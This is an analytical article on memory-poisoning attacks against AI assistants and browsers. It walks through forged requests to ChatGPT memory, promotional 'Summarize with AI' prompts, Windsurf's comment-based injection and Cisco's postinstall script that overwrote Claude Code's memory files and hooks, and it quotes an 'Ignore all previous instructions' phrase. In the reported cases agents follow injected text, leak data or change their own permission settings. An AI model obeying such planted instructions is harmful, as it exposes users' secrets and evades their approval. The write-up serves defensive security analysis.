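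In every earlier attack on ChatGPT's memory, the attacker had to trick the model into calling the memory tool. A forged request works without the model, as long as the server accepts the user's login as proof that she wanted the change. Training the model to refuse hostile instructions would therefore not help, nor would the block on tool calls that Rehberger proposed, because there is no tool call. The user would probably not see "Memory updated" either, because ChatGPT writes no reply. The model is involved only later, when it recalls the planted entry.

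All of this assumes that the request wrote directly to the memory store, but LayerX's wording is ambiguous. The firm also says a forged request could let an attacker "query" an AI system, which means sending it a prompt. Tenable had found that a link to ChatGPT could submit a prompt automatically. If LayerX's page did something similar, saving the memory would still have depended on the model's response, but the model would have processed the attacker's words as the user's.

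The two versions need different fixes. An anti-forgery token on memory changes would stop a direct write, but not a prompt submitted through a link. Lax cookies wouldn't stop that prompt either, because the browser sends them when a user follows an ordinary link. To prevent it, OpenAI would have to make ChatGPT wait for the user to press "send".

### The altered script

LayerX demonstrated the effect on a user who was "vibe coding", or describing a program to an AI and leaving the details to it. When the user asked for a script, ChatGPT followed the planted memory and added code to download more code from an outside server. Such a script could also try to run the downloaded code with elevated privileges, which would let it change more of the computer than an ordinary program could.

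LayerX wrote that the attack could "execute remote code", a phrase that security engineers normally use when an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine. The phrase leaves out a step: in the demonstration, ChatGPT only wrote the script, and the user still had to download and run it. A programmer who read the script first might notice the unfamiliar address, but someone who is vibe coding may well not read it, so the danger is real.

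ChatGPT also attached a warning to the script, which LayerX considered mild and easy to miss in the surrounding text. LayerX added that ChatGPT might block some attempts and let well-disguised code through without a warning, but it gave no counts for any of these outcomes. In The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025), the firm made the stronger claim that ordinary prompts could trigger code downloads or data theft "without tripping meaningful safeguards". That claim is hard to reconcile with a published example in which ChatGPT did warn the user.

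The script is reasonable evidence that a planted memory can influence the code ChatGPT writes, but not evidence of how the memory got there. ChatGPT would presumably have written the same script if someone had typed the instruction into the account by hand.

### Missing details and missing replies

LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details so that attackers could not copy the attack. This is normal for an unfixed flaw, but it means outsiders can't tell which request the page forged or which defence failed. LayerX mentions "an authentication cookie or token" but doesn't specify which the attack used. A browser attaches cookies automatically, whereas a site's own script usually has to add a login token, and a page on another site can't normally add it. If ChatGPT's memory store required such a token, a simple forged request would have failed.

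LayerX also had a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells browser security. Akamai, which later acquired the firm, has republished the report under its 2025 date. Press coverage added no tests. For instance, *LayerX Exposes Critical Flaw in OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (Underhill, 2025) restated the firm's account and figures. Nobody appears to have independently confirmed the forged write.

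OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied to the report in public. eWeek's *ChatGPT Atlas Vulnerability Turns AI Browser Into Weapon* cites OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who had acknowledged that prompt injection was unsolved. Request forgery is a different problem that has largely been solved. eWeek also passed on advice to update or uninstall Atlas until patches arrived, but uninstalling it would not protect anyone if the attack worked from every browser.

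It is equally unclear whether OpenAI fixed the flaw. OpenAI's release notes for the browser, *ChatGPT Atlas*, mention no repair to memory or to request checks up to March 2026. This is weak evidence that the flaw remains, because OpenAI would make such a repair on ChatGPT's servers, without users needing a new browser version. The company may have fixed the flaw without announcing it, or failed to reproduce it.

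Users can reduce the risk by logging out of ChatGPT before opening unfamiliar links, because a forged request needs an active login. In Atlas, an incognito window had the same effect because the user was signed out of ChatGPT there.

### The phishing test

LayerX argued that Atlas users were in particular danger because the browser was bad at blocking malicious pages. LayerX tried 103 real attacks, and Atlas let 97 through. LayerX concluded from this that Atlas users were "up to 90% more vulnerable" than users of Chrome or Edge.

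| Browser | Attacks stopped | Attacks let through | How many Atlas let through by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 5.8% | 94.2% | |
| Chrome | 47% | 53% | 1.8 times as many |
| Edge | 53% | 47% | 2.0 times as many |

The 90% figure is based on how many attacks each browser stopped. Atlas stopped 5.8%, Chrome 47% and Edge 53%, so Atlas stopped 88% fewer than Chrome and 89% fewer than Edge. But a user's exposure depends on the attacks that get through, and Atlas let through 78% more than Chrome and 100% more than Edge.

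LayerX's figure is close to correct only by coincidence. If one browser stopped 1% of attacks and another stopped 10%, the same method would count the first browser's users as "90% more vulnerable", although only 10% more attacks would get through to them.

With six of 103 attacks stopped, the true rate for attacks of this kind is probably between 2% and 12%, still far below Chrome's, so chance does not explain the gap. The choice of attacks is a bigger uncertainty, because LayerX had tested the other browsers earlier and did not specify whether "the same test" meant the same pages. Two other AI browsers, Comet and Genspark, had stopped only 7%, but a third, Dia, did about as well as Chrome, so adding an assistant did not make poor filtering inevitable.

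The test measured how easily a user could reach a malicious page, not whether that page could write to ChatGPT's memory. An attacker could also put the forged request on a new page that no filter recognises yet.

### What an AI browser adds

LayerX was also concerned that Atlas users are logged in to ChatGPT by default. A forged request would work equally well against someone logged in through Chrome, but Chrome users can browse without a ChatGPT session. The assistant is part of Atlas, and few people would sign out of it before opening a link.

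Atlas could also read the page the user was viewing, and it added a new kind of memory called "browser memories". When these were turned on, ChatGPT kept details from the sites a user visited and used them in later answers. Users could view these memories, archive them, or delete them by clearing their browsing history. A switch in the address bar stopped ChatGPT from seeing a site or forming memories there. From December 2025, users could also select text on a page and choose "Ask ChatGPT to remember", so a memory the user approved could contain text written by a stranger.

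OpenAI blocked ChatGPT from reading or writing memories in agent mode, where ChatGPT operates the browser itself. This restriction would not have affected the attack LayerX described, in which the web page sends the request without involving the agent.

OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the closure as a product reshuffle rather than a retreat from browsing. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains that the browsing features moved to ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension. Closing Atlas would not have fixed a flaw in ChatGPT's memory store.

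### Facts from different sites in one memory

An ordinary browser uses the same-origin policy to keep websites apart, but an assistant that remembers several sites can combine their contents. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested this on seven products, including Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, and Perplexity's Comet (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026).

Their test pages contained statements by a fictional character named Alice about animals she liked. Near the end of the experiments, they asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it correctly listed seven, citing past conversations and pages they had visited. Atlas and Gemini also used chat history across tabs, though not consistently.

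The researchers point out that a hostile site could have added a false animal to the list just by naming it. The assistant would have to read the page, but the page would need no hidden instruction, so a filter for injected commands would have nothing to detect. The researchers showed that the conditions for this attack existed but did not carry it out.

Their more serious example is a phishing site that imitates the user's bank and lists a false phone number. The assistant may recognise the site as fake during the visit. But when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, its memory may contain the number but not the fact that the site was fake. The Atlas tests make this more plausible, because ChatGPT did not reliably match labels to the right content when the researchers labelled tabs and asked about them later. Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists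 warn* quotes Roesner as saying that some agents mixed information from different sites, probably because they were revising and compressing their memory.

### Agents that send the request themselves

AI browsers can also bring back request forgery on sites that have already defended against it. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes tests of several AI browsers. The security firm does not name them because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. The agents automatically used the user's cookies, so text on a hostile page could make an agent open another site where the user was logged in, read private information there and send it out.

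Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a version that changes data, in which the agent fills in and submits a form on another site. The usual defences would not detect the forgery, because the agent uses the site's genuine page and the request therefore includes the correct token, the cookie and the expected Origin header. Unlike LayerX's attack, this one requires the model to follow injected instructions. The researchers had a working injection only for Atlas in agent mode, where they used it to steal data across sites, and they had asked the agent to do what the page instructed. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack.

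Nobody appears to have used an agent in this way to change an assistant's memory. OpenAI's rule against memory access in agent mode addresses the obvious route. A complete rule would also have to stop the agent from opening ChatGPT's website and changing the memories there, as a user can.

### False browsing histories

An assistant that can summarise a user's browsing history treats it as a record of the user's interests, but outsiders can alter it. Trail of Bits found that some AI browsers added the agent's visits to the history or let the agent add entries itself, so an injected instruction could fill the history with illegal sites. Atlas did not record pages visited in agent mode.

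The security firm Zenity presented a simpler method at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. A malicious website moved rapidly through a series of addresses, leaving a browser history that suggested the user had been visiting extreme pornography sites or researching embarrassing illnesses. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that this worked on all five products tested: Atlas, Comet, Edge with Copilot, Chrome with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude extension. As with LayerX's forged request, the attacker did not have to manipulate the model, because the browser created the false record.

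History entries are not strictly saved memories, since the assistant did not write them as notes about the user. But they could have a similar effect if an employer or relative asked the assistant on a shared computer what the user had been reading. SC Media reports that only Google fixed every flaw Zenity reported to it. The other companies could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not think they were worth fixing or had seen them before.

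### Reading Comet's memory

Three weeks before the Tainted Memories report, LayerX published an attack that read an assistant's memory instead of changing it. *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (Gispan, 2025) describes a link that opened Comet with the attacker's instructions in the address. One part of the address made Comet consult its memory instead of searching the web, as it normally would. Comet then encoded what it found and sent it to the attacker's server. The encoding was enough to get the data past Comet's checks on outgoing data.

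The memory could include an email the user had asked Comet to rewrite, or details of a meeting Comet had scheduled. According to aicentral's *Open Sesame!*, Perplexity at first classified the report as having no security impact. This case is better documented than the forged write to ChatGPT because LayerX explained how the link worked.

### Extending the same-origin policy

Trail of Bits proposes that an AI browser keep a list of the sites whose content has entered a chat. The agent could send requests freely if the list were empty, but only to the listed site if there were just one. If there were two or more, it could send no requests, because nobody could tell which site had influenced the model.

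Memory makes this rule hard to apply. If stored notes from several sites load at the start of a chat, the agent could not send any requests from the first message on. If the browser ignores those notes when it makes the list, planted text enters the chat without a label. The browser would have to record the source of each note, as Kasabji advised, and load only the notes that fit the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner likewise recommend tracking the origin of everything an agent reads.

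*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) provides some evidence that a browser can enforce such separation without much loss of speed or capability. The researchers added a mechanism called SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser. It eliminated violations of the same-origin policy on their own benchmark, slowed the browser by 2% to 6%, and did not significantly reduce its ability to complete tasks.

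The false bank number would remain a problem even then. The user opened the phishing page herself, so the assistant broke no rule by reading it, and it can repeat the number later without access to any other site.

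## Businesses that plant recommendations through "Summarize with AI" links

Security researchers staged all the memory attacks described so far, mostly on their own accounts. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying a similar technique on the public. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that also sent the reader's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a good source. Microsoft named the practice AI recommendation poisoning. Marketers had been promoting it openly since the summer of 2025, and some saw it as little different from a "share" button.

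### What the button sends

Several assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address. The address opens the assistant's site, and a parameter in it, often called "q", holds the text that will appear in the input box. People can use such a link as a shortcut for a question they ask often, but anyone can write one and put it behind a button.

Microsoft explained the trick with a made-up website called productivityhub. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the site's page as an article with ten productivity tips and a purple "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking the button opens an AI assistant, which Microsoft does not name, with a prompt already in the input box. Microsoft then shows the assistant's stored memories, which list productivityhub as a trusted source for future recommendations.

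The prompt combined a request for the summary the reader wanted with an instruction from the site's owner to remember the site. The label mentioned only the summary. People click to get the summary, and once it appears, they have little reason to wonder whether the assistant did anything else.

Microsoft's walk-through goes straight from the filled input box to the stored memory, so it doesn't show whether the reader had to press Enter or whether the assistant said it had saved something. If the prompt waits in the box, the reader can still delete the second request, but Microsoft says elsewhere in the post that these links ran automatically. The walk-through ends with the stored entry and doesn't show the assistant recommending productivityhub.

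### Why the assistant trusts the whole prompt

Defences that separate the user's requests from outside text offer little protection here. A prompt from a link arrives through the input box, so the assistant treats every word as the user's, including those the company added.

When a hostile web page contains an instruction to save a memory, a careful model should refuse because the user never asked for it. With a "Summarize with AI" link, the user does appear to have asked. People also do tell assistants to remember which sources they like, so a model that refused the request would be rejecting an ordinary, intended use of memory.

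Rehberger's proposal to block tool calls after outside text has entered the chat would not reliably help, because the model could save the memory before opening the article. His taint tracking would work only if the software treated the link itself as an outside source.

That should be much easier than spotting a hostile sentence in a document. The assistant's own software extracts the prompt from the web address, so it could record where the text came from and ask the user to confirm before saving any memory requested in the prompt. People who made their own shortcuts would have to confirm a little more often. *Reprompt* (2026), a report from the data-security firm Varonis, recommends more broadly that vendors treat pre-filled prompts as untrusted at every stage of processing.

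### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's researchers came across the practice while investigating prompt injection and attacks like Reprompt, according to the company's threat intelligence podcast. Over 60 days, they reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and food.

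In most of the published examples, the business asks the assistant for a summary and then asks it to remember the business favourably. An education service wanted assistants to remember it as a trusted source for citations, and a financial blog wanted to be remembered as the "go-to source" for cryptocurrency. A security vendor also used the technique. The most aggressive prompts contained full marketing copy, such as a full list of a sales platform's features. One promoted a web domain easily confused with a well-known site.

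These figures count attempts, and each prompt counts once however many people it reached. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It said only that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The post does include a search query that customers of Microsoft's Defender security product can use to find out who in their organisation clicked such a link.

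More than 31 businesses very probably do this, because Microsoft took its sample from email and the buttons are mainly on websites. The researchers would also have missed some links if their queries resembled the ones Microsoft published, which match links with an assistant's name in the domain and a parameter called "q" or "prompt". Those queries would miss the links that marketing tools produce to open Grok through X, which have a parameter called "text", and to open Google's AI Mode, which use the ordinary Google search address.

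The queries also select prompts containing words such as "remember", "trusted" and "future". Microsoft reports that every prompt it found included a request for lasting influence. If it searched for those words, that result reflects the search terms more than AI buttons in general.

Microsoft's introduction gives "over 50" prompts, but its findings give exactly 50. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, misreports this as "over 50 companies". The correct number of companies is 31, as Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* reports.

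### CiteMET and its makers

Microsoft traced the practice to free tools and named two, both of which derive from a method called CiteMET, short for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". The marketer Metehan Yesilyurt (2025) proposed the method in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* in June 2025, when he was losing visitors from Google. He compared it to building an email list, because each click would leave the site's name with one more potential visitor.

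His sample prompts are instructions for an assistant to summarise one of his articles and remember his site as an authority on AI and search. He also suggested that online shops run a campaign before Black Friday, so that customers who clicked the buttons would already have the brand in their assistants' memory when they began asking what to buy. The delay between writing a memory and recalling it makes memory injection hard to trace, and he saw that delay as a commercial advantage.

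*AI Share Button URL Creator*, Yesilyurt's online tool, produces the links and the button code, and is advertised as a way to build a brand's "presence in AI memory". The other tool, citemet, is a package for programmers. In *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, Berry (2025) explains that the package takes a website's page address and brand name and generates links for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other assistants. The template in his example asks the assistant to summarise the page and remember the brand as an expert. Berry, who helps maintain the package, tells users not to write prompts such as "Ignore all previous instructions", because AI platforms detect such wording, which a polite request to remember a brand doesn't contain.

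Yesilyurt argued that the buttons are useful to readers and let a site influence how an assistant introduces the site's work. Most of his examples for particular industries support the first claim, and they don't include a request to remember anything. A recipe site's button sends ChatGPT a request to adapt a dish for a special diet, and a property site's button sends a question about a house as an investment. After Microsoft's report, Yesilyurt told de Wet that he had never intended "remember" to be coercive (*Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, 2026).

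Yesilyurt also suggests using link shorteners to count clicks, which makes the added request harder to notice. Microsoft tells users to hover over a button and check the address before clicking, but a shortened link would show neither the assistant's name nor the prompt. Hovering is rarely possible on a phone, and Berry says most people use AI on mobile devices.

A few days after his first post, Yesilyurt wrote in *CiteMET Method Part 2* (2025) that he had begun ending his articles with a note telling AI systems to cite his site as a primary source on certain subjects. He called this structured data and denied that it was spam. It is also an attempt at indirect prompt injection, although a visible one. To test whether assistants obeyed such text, he published a page of instructions for language models and asked ChatGPT to open it. ChatGPT did not follow the instructions, but it may never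 have read them, because it had searched its index and found another of his test pages.

### Is it a bookmark?

In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, gives the fullest defence of the buttons. He condemns hidden text that tells an assistant to promote a site. But he thinks a visible prompt is closer to a bookmark when the user chooses to run it, and he points out that it affects only that user's assistant. His example prompt, from a button on a recipe for air fryer cod, requests a summary and includes an instruction to associate the site with expertise in such recipes "for future reference".

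Whether these links count as memory injection depends on what the user understood. A user who clicks "Summarize" and sends the prompt without reading to the end has not approved the memory, even if the full prompt was on the screen, whereas a user who clicks a button labelled "Remember this site" has. Markee says users can edit or ignore the prompt, but this is true only when the assistant waits for them to press Enter.

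Another weakness of the bookmark comparison is that a bookmark only records that a person wanted to find a page again, while the cod prompt also describes the site as an expert source. A first-time visitor may have no opinion about the site's expertise, but the assistant could later repeat that judgement to them as a reason to trust the site.

It is unclear how much the companies gain. Markee reports results from Leite's Culinaria, a well-known food blog that added both AI buttons and written summaries in June 2025. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 in one five-month period to 1,835 in the same period a year later. The written summaries and the general growth in ChatGPT use may have caused some of this rise. Readers did find the buttons useful, clicking 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions but only 745 times for a summary. Markee concedes there is no evidence that the buttons directly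 improve a site's search ranking or make AI systems cite it more.

The promoters also disagree about whether the influence extends beyond one person's account. Berry suggests that if enough people share a brand with their assistants, the conversations may enter the training data of future models and affect everyone's answers, but offers no evidence for this. Markee says the buttons do not retrain models.

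### Search poisoning and adware

Microsoft chose the word "poisoning" by analogy with search engine optimisation (SEO) poisoning, in which someone manipulates search results so that a page ranks higher and draws people who would otherwise not have visited it. Microsoft gives the example of Gootloader, malware that criminals have spread this way. It also compares planted recommendations to adware, software that gets onto a person's device and keeps showing advertisements.

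Like SEO poisoning, the links are meant to make one source more prominent than it deserves. But a manipulated ranking is visible to everyone who searches, including competitors and the search company, which can demote the page for all users at once. A planted memory affects only the account of the person who clicked, so no competitor will see it and the vendor would have to find and remove it account by account.

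In that respect the practice is more like adware, which also persists on the user's side without proper consent. Adware is easier to notice, though, because a pop-up is obviously an advertisement and a security program can detect the software that produces it. A planted memory is one sentence among others in the assistant's memory, and the recommendation it produces looks like the assistant's own judgement.

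The comparison also makes the companies look worse than the evidence warrants. Microsoft's table lists ordinary marketing methods, such as links and hashtags, as SEO poisoning techniques. Gootloader is malware that infects computers, whereas a prompt telling an assistant to remember a cooking site may at worst lead someone to a poor recipe. Prompts from companies that sell health advice or investments could do more harm, and Microsoft found several from both fields.

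### Which links still work

A link can plant a memory only if the assistant accepts the prompt in the link and then saves what the prompt asks it to save. Published tests focus on the first step. *Share to AI*, a WordPress plugin from EwebMarketing that adds AI buttons to websites, lists which assistants accept a prompt from a web address and which don't. As of August 2026, its list conflicts with other accounts of Gemini and Copilot.

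| Assistant | Does a link fill in the prompt? | Reported case of a prompt running without the user sending it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Tenable, 2025 |
| Claude | Yes, sometimes with a warning | Oasis Security, in the desktop app |
| Copilot (personal accounts) | Disputed | Varonis, 2026, since fixed |
| Gemini | Disputed | – |
| Perplexity | Yes | LayerX, 2025, in the Comet browser |
| Grok | Yes | – |

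Copilot has the best-documented history. In *Reprompt*, Varonis found that Copilot ran a prompt from a link as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. Microsoft patched the flaw. In *CoSnitch* (2026), Varonis found that such a link only filled in the prompt, but that adding a second, undocumented parameter made Copilot run it at once. Varonis reported this to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on 18 August 2026. Copilot still had this flaw when Microsoft published its warning about "Summarize with AI" buttons.

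CoSnitch also included a memory write, but Varonis demonstrated it through a web page. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, hidden text made Copilot save an instruction to memory, and the user received a normal summary. In one example, the researchers planted a claim that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. They listed memory poisoning among what a link could do, but concentrated on using links to steal data.

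*Share to AI* says Claude may show a security banner when a link fills in a prompt. The banner helps only if the user can see the whole prompt before sending it. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a link that put invisible text into Claude's input box, so a user could approve a prompt after reading only part of it. Anthropic has fixed that flaw. In a later report on Claude's desktop app, Oasis Security found that a single click could run a prompt the user had neither seen nor approved. Both attacks were designed to steal conversations, but either method could presumably have delivered a request to remember something.

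Berry gives a link format for Gemini that he says carries a prompt, but *Share to AI* says that Gemini ignores prompts in links and that earlier versions of the plugin opened it with an empty box. It says the same of Copilot, although Varonis reported that Copilot accepted such links. For these assistants, the button now copies the prompt to the reader's clipboard, opens the assistant and tells the reader to paste. Businesses can therefore continue the practice even if a vendor stops accepting prompts in links. Pasted text also counts as the user's own words, and the software no longer has a web address showing that the text came from elsewhere.

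Nobody appears to have published an assistant-by-assistant test of whether these links still create memories. Microsoft says it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot in several cases, but doesn't specify which behaviour. Yesilyurt found early on that the method worked poorly on ChatGPT's free plan, because ChatGPT might not be able to summarise a page from its address alone. He recommended putting the brand's name in the prompt so the assistant would still receive it.

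Even if an assistant declines to save the note during the chat, the request stays in the chat history, where it looks like the user wrote it. An assistant that compiles memories from past chats might save the note later.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, recorded the practice in its database as an "AI incident", a label for cases in which harm has occurred. The entry has no regulatory force. Its AI-generated justification for the label is also weak, because it cites attempts tracked by Microsoft as evidence of harm, and an attempt harms nobody if the assistant ignores the request.

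### Commercial use and criminal use

There is good evidence that businesses plant recommendations this way. Microsoft found the prompts in real email, and marketers have published the same kind of prompt, along with tools and instructions, under their own names. Markee's cod recipe is a live example from a named site. He says hundreds of bloggers have experimented with AI buttons, helped by plugins from companies such as Feast, Hubbub and Shareaholic, although these buttons don't necessarily ask the assistant to remember anything.

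There is much less evidence that the practice has misled anyone. Microsoft describes hypothetical scenarios in which a business fails after an assistant recommends putting its reserves into cryptocurrency, and a parent doesn't learn about the dangers of a children's game. Earlier demonstrations by Rehberger and others make it plausible that a stored preference would affect a later recommendation. It is unknown how often a company's planted sentence changes what real customers read or buy.

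Criminal use appears to be rare so far. Kasabji told IT Pro that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations came from security researchers. Microsoft reported that every prompt in its study came from a real business, not from hackers or scammers. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone has exploited CoSnitch.

These statements describe what defenders have noticed, and a planted memory is hard to notice. Varonis says that a memory write in Copilot creates no file or log entry that security software would flag, and that the only record is on a settings page few users open. Microsoft was looking for promotional prompts, so its sample would probably not have included prompts written by criminals. On the other hand, criminals may have shown little interest partly because someone who can persuade a victim to click a link can also send them to a fake login page,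 which brings a quicker reward.

Criminals could use the same links and free tools to plant a false customer-service number instead of a company's name. The prompt that promoted a confusingly named domain was already close to this kind of fraud, whatever its author intended. Criminals might also exploit memories that honest companies have planted. Microsoft warns that an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may also trust the site's comments and forum posts, which strangers can write.

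Microsoft advises users to review their stored memories, delete any they do not recognise, and ask the assistant for references when a recommendation seems odd. Entries from these buttons should be easier to recognise than most planted memories because they usually name a company and praise it. For organisations, Kasabji recommends that a person approve every payment or contract before an AI system can act on it. This would stop an assistant from buying something on its own, but it would not have helped the finance chief in Microsoft's story, who personally approved the contract after asking the assistant for advice.

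## Automatic memories in coding assistants: Windsurf and Claude Code

A planted recommendation does harm only when a person acts on it, but a coding assistant can itself edit a software project's files, run commands on the programmer's computer, and often read the passwords the program uses. In 2025, Johann Rehberger got Windsurf's model to save a malicious note to memory. In 2026, researchers at the network company Cisco got Claude Code to install a software package whose script bypassed the model and overwrote Claude Code's memory files.

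### Why coding assistants keep notes

Without memory, a programmer would have to explain the project again in every session, including which command runs the tests and where new files belong. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two ways Claude Code avoids this. The programmer can write instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes, called auto memory, based on the programmer's corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both at the start of every session.

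Different people can access the two kinds of memory. A team usually stores CLAUDE.md with the project's code, so a stranger can propose a change to it in a pull request, which someone on the team accepts or rejects. Auto memory stays in the user's home directory on one machine.

A false note about how to write code can affect more people than one about a user's diet, because the assistant repeats the mistake in file after file, and anyone who later runs the program can be affected. Deleting the planted note doesn't repair the code that the assistant wrote while the note was stored.

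### A comment in a C file

Windsurf is a code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code, with a built-in agent called Cascade. Rehberger found a tool called create_memory in Cascade's system prompt. According to Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, Cascade could run this tool without asking the user.

He demonstrated this by putting an injection in a comment in a C program. Programmers write comments for each other, and the computer ignores them when it builds the program, but Cascade reads the whole file. When the developer asked Cascade to analyse the file, it followed the instructions in the comment and saved a memory. The developer didn't need to have the file open.

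The planted memory made Windsurf send details of later conversations to an outside server in the address of an image, as SpAIware had done with ChatGPT. Windsurf loaded images from any website, and an attacker could make the image a single transparent pixel so that the developer wouldn't see it.

Rehberger had already shown that an attacker could steal data from Windsurf once without using memory. In Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, a comment made Cascade read a .env file, where programmers commonly keep passwords and access keys, and send its contents out through a tool for opening web pages. That tool didn't need approval either. With a planted memory, the leak could continue after the developer had closed the malicious file and moved on to other work.

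His screenshots show the memory tool running, the stored entry, and conversation details in the server's log. He withheld the injected text because Windsurf had not fixed the flaws, and he gave no success rate. He warned that a memory could make Cascade add a backdoor to every program, but his example only leaked data.

The only sign of the memory write was a small change in the bottom right of the window, and finding the stored entry took a couple of clicks in the settings. Rehberger had at first missed a few new memories during normal use of Windsurf. The company did not answer his questions for almost three months. It contacted him around the time he published and promised fixes, but gave no date.

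### Suggested memories

Rehberger recommended that assistants suggest memories and let the user decide whether to save them. He says two other agents, Devin and Manus, work this way. An injected comment could still produce a suggestion, but the assistant wouldn't save it unless the developer accepted.

This protects only the memory store. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises 15 of Rehberger's reports on AI tools, including several in which injected text made Devin run arbitrary commands and leak secrets. An attacker who can do that may not need a saved memory.

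An agent that can edit files may also be able to change its own configuration. Willison describes an injection that made GitHub Copilot change a settings file so that it would run commands without asking for approval. A similar attack made the coding agent Amp give itself permission to run new commands. Like a saved memory, a changed setting lasts beyond the chat. Requiring approval in the memory tool therefore isn't enough if the agent can change the same files with its ordinary editing tool.

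### An install script that rewrote Claude Code's memory

Claude Code's memories are text files, so any program with access to the user's home directory can change them. Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco exploited this in *Identifying and Remediating a Persistent Memory Compromise in Claude Code* (2026).

Their attack began when a user asked Claude Code to set up an unfamiliar project. Claude offered to use npm, a standard tool for installing JavaScript software, to install the packages the project needed. The user agreed and accepted a dialog about trusting the project, and Claude ran the installation. An npm package can include a "postinstall" script, which runs automatically after installation. Many packages use these scripts for harmless setup, but criminals have long used them to deliver malware.

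Cisco's script made three changes:

- It overwrote MEMORY.md, the main file of Claude's own notes, for every project on the machine.
- It changed the user's global settings for hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed points. The hook Cisco chose runs before every prompt and adds its output to the model's context.
- It added a shortcut to the user's command line that turned auto memory back on whenever the user started Claude Code.

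The hook gave the attacker another way to insert text if the user cleaned up the memory files. Because of the shortcut, switching auto memory off would not help for long. The changes also survived a restart and affected projects unrelated to the malicious package.

In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code put the first 200 lines of MEMORY.md into the system prompt. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude followed it each time. They then planted bad security advice and asked Claude where to store an API key, a password a program uses to reach an outside service.

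A good answer would recommend keeping the key out of the project's shared code, for example in a .env file that stays on the programmer's machine. The poisoned assistant, Claude, recommended writing the key into a source file and committing it, which would save it in the project's permanent history, where anyone with access to the code could copy it. Claude also advised against .env files, offered to create the insecure files itself and gave no warning.

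Cisco published one such exchange and did not report how many attempts it made, so it is unclear how reliably Claude gave this advice. In that exchange, a planted note led Claude to reverse a basic security recommendation on a question that programmers commonly ask.

### Persuading the model or going around it

In the Windsurf attack, the attacker controlled only some text, and the memory write depended on the model following that text. A model more resistant to injected instructions might not have followed it, and a confirmation step would have given the developer a chance to stop the write.

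In the Claude Code attack, Claude started the installation, but the attacker's script then ran with the user's permissions and wrote directly to the disk, so the model had no opportunity to refuse the new notes. According to *How Claude Code Memory Works*, Claude Code displays "Writing memory" when Claude saves a note, but here the script saved the notes without Claude. LayerX claimed that a forged web request could similarly change ChatGPT's memory store without involving the model.

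The user had approved the installation but knew nothing about the memory files. In the Einstein attack on Gemini, too, the user's "yes" triggered an action the user hadn't been asked about.

Cisco's attack needs much more access than Rehberger's, and an attacker with that access has simpler options. The same script could have copied the user's API keys and sent them away immediately, so the attack is less alarming as a way into a computer. Anthropic told Cisco that it considers scripts running under the user's account to be trusted.

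The attack is useful mainly because its effects can persist and spread. Removing the malicious package would leave the planted notes in place, and if the assistant gives bad advice for months, insecure code can reach colleagues who never installed the package.

### What version 2.1.50 changed

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50. Models are generally trained to give the system prompt more weight than other text, so a planted note now has less authority when it conflicts with Anthropic's instructions. Cisco said the change significantly reduced the problem.

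According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of auto memory into every session, and Claude treats it as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude can therefore follow a note in that memory but isn't required to.

The lower rank should help most against a note that tells Claude to disregard its safety rules. It should help less against one that resembles an ordinary project convention, such as which file holds the access keys, because such a note may not conflict with anything in the system prompt. Cisco doesn't report repeating the API key question after the update.

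The change also doesn't stop a script from overwriting the files. Cisco mentions no change to hooks, which can still add text to the context. Claude Code warns users when a project's CLAUDE.md tries to import a file from outside the project, to protect them from what other people have committed. It usually skips this warning for the CLAUDE.md in the user's home directory because it assumes the user wrote that file, but a script like Cisco's could have written it instead.

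Anthropic recommends a different hook for rules that must hold whatever Claude decides. This hook runs before a tool call and can block the call. A programmer could use one to reject any commit that contains an access key. The hook is more reliable than a written instruction, but a script running as the user could presumably delete it, since Cisco's script was able to rewrite the hook settings. Companies can also set rules centrally, which should be harder for such a script to change.

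### Can outside text reach Claude Code's memory?

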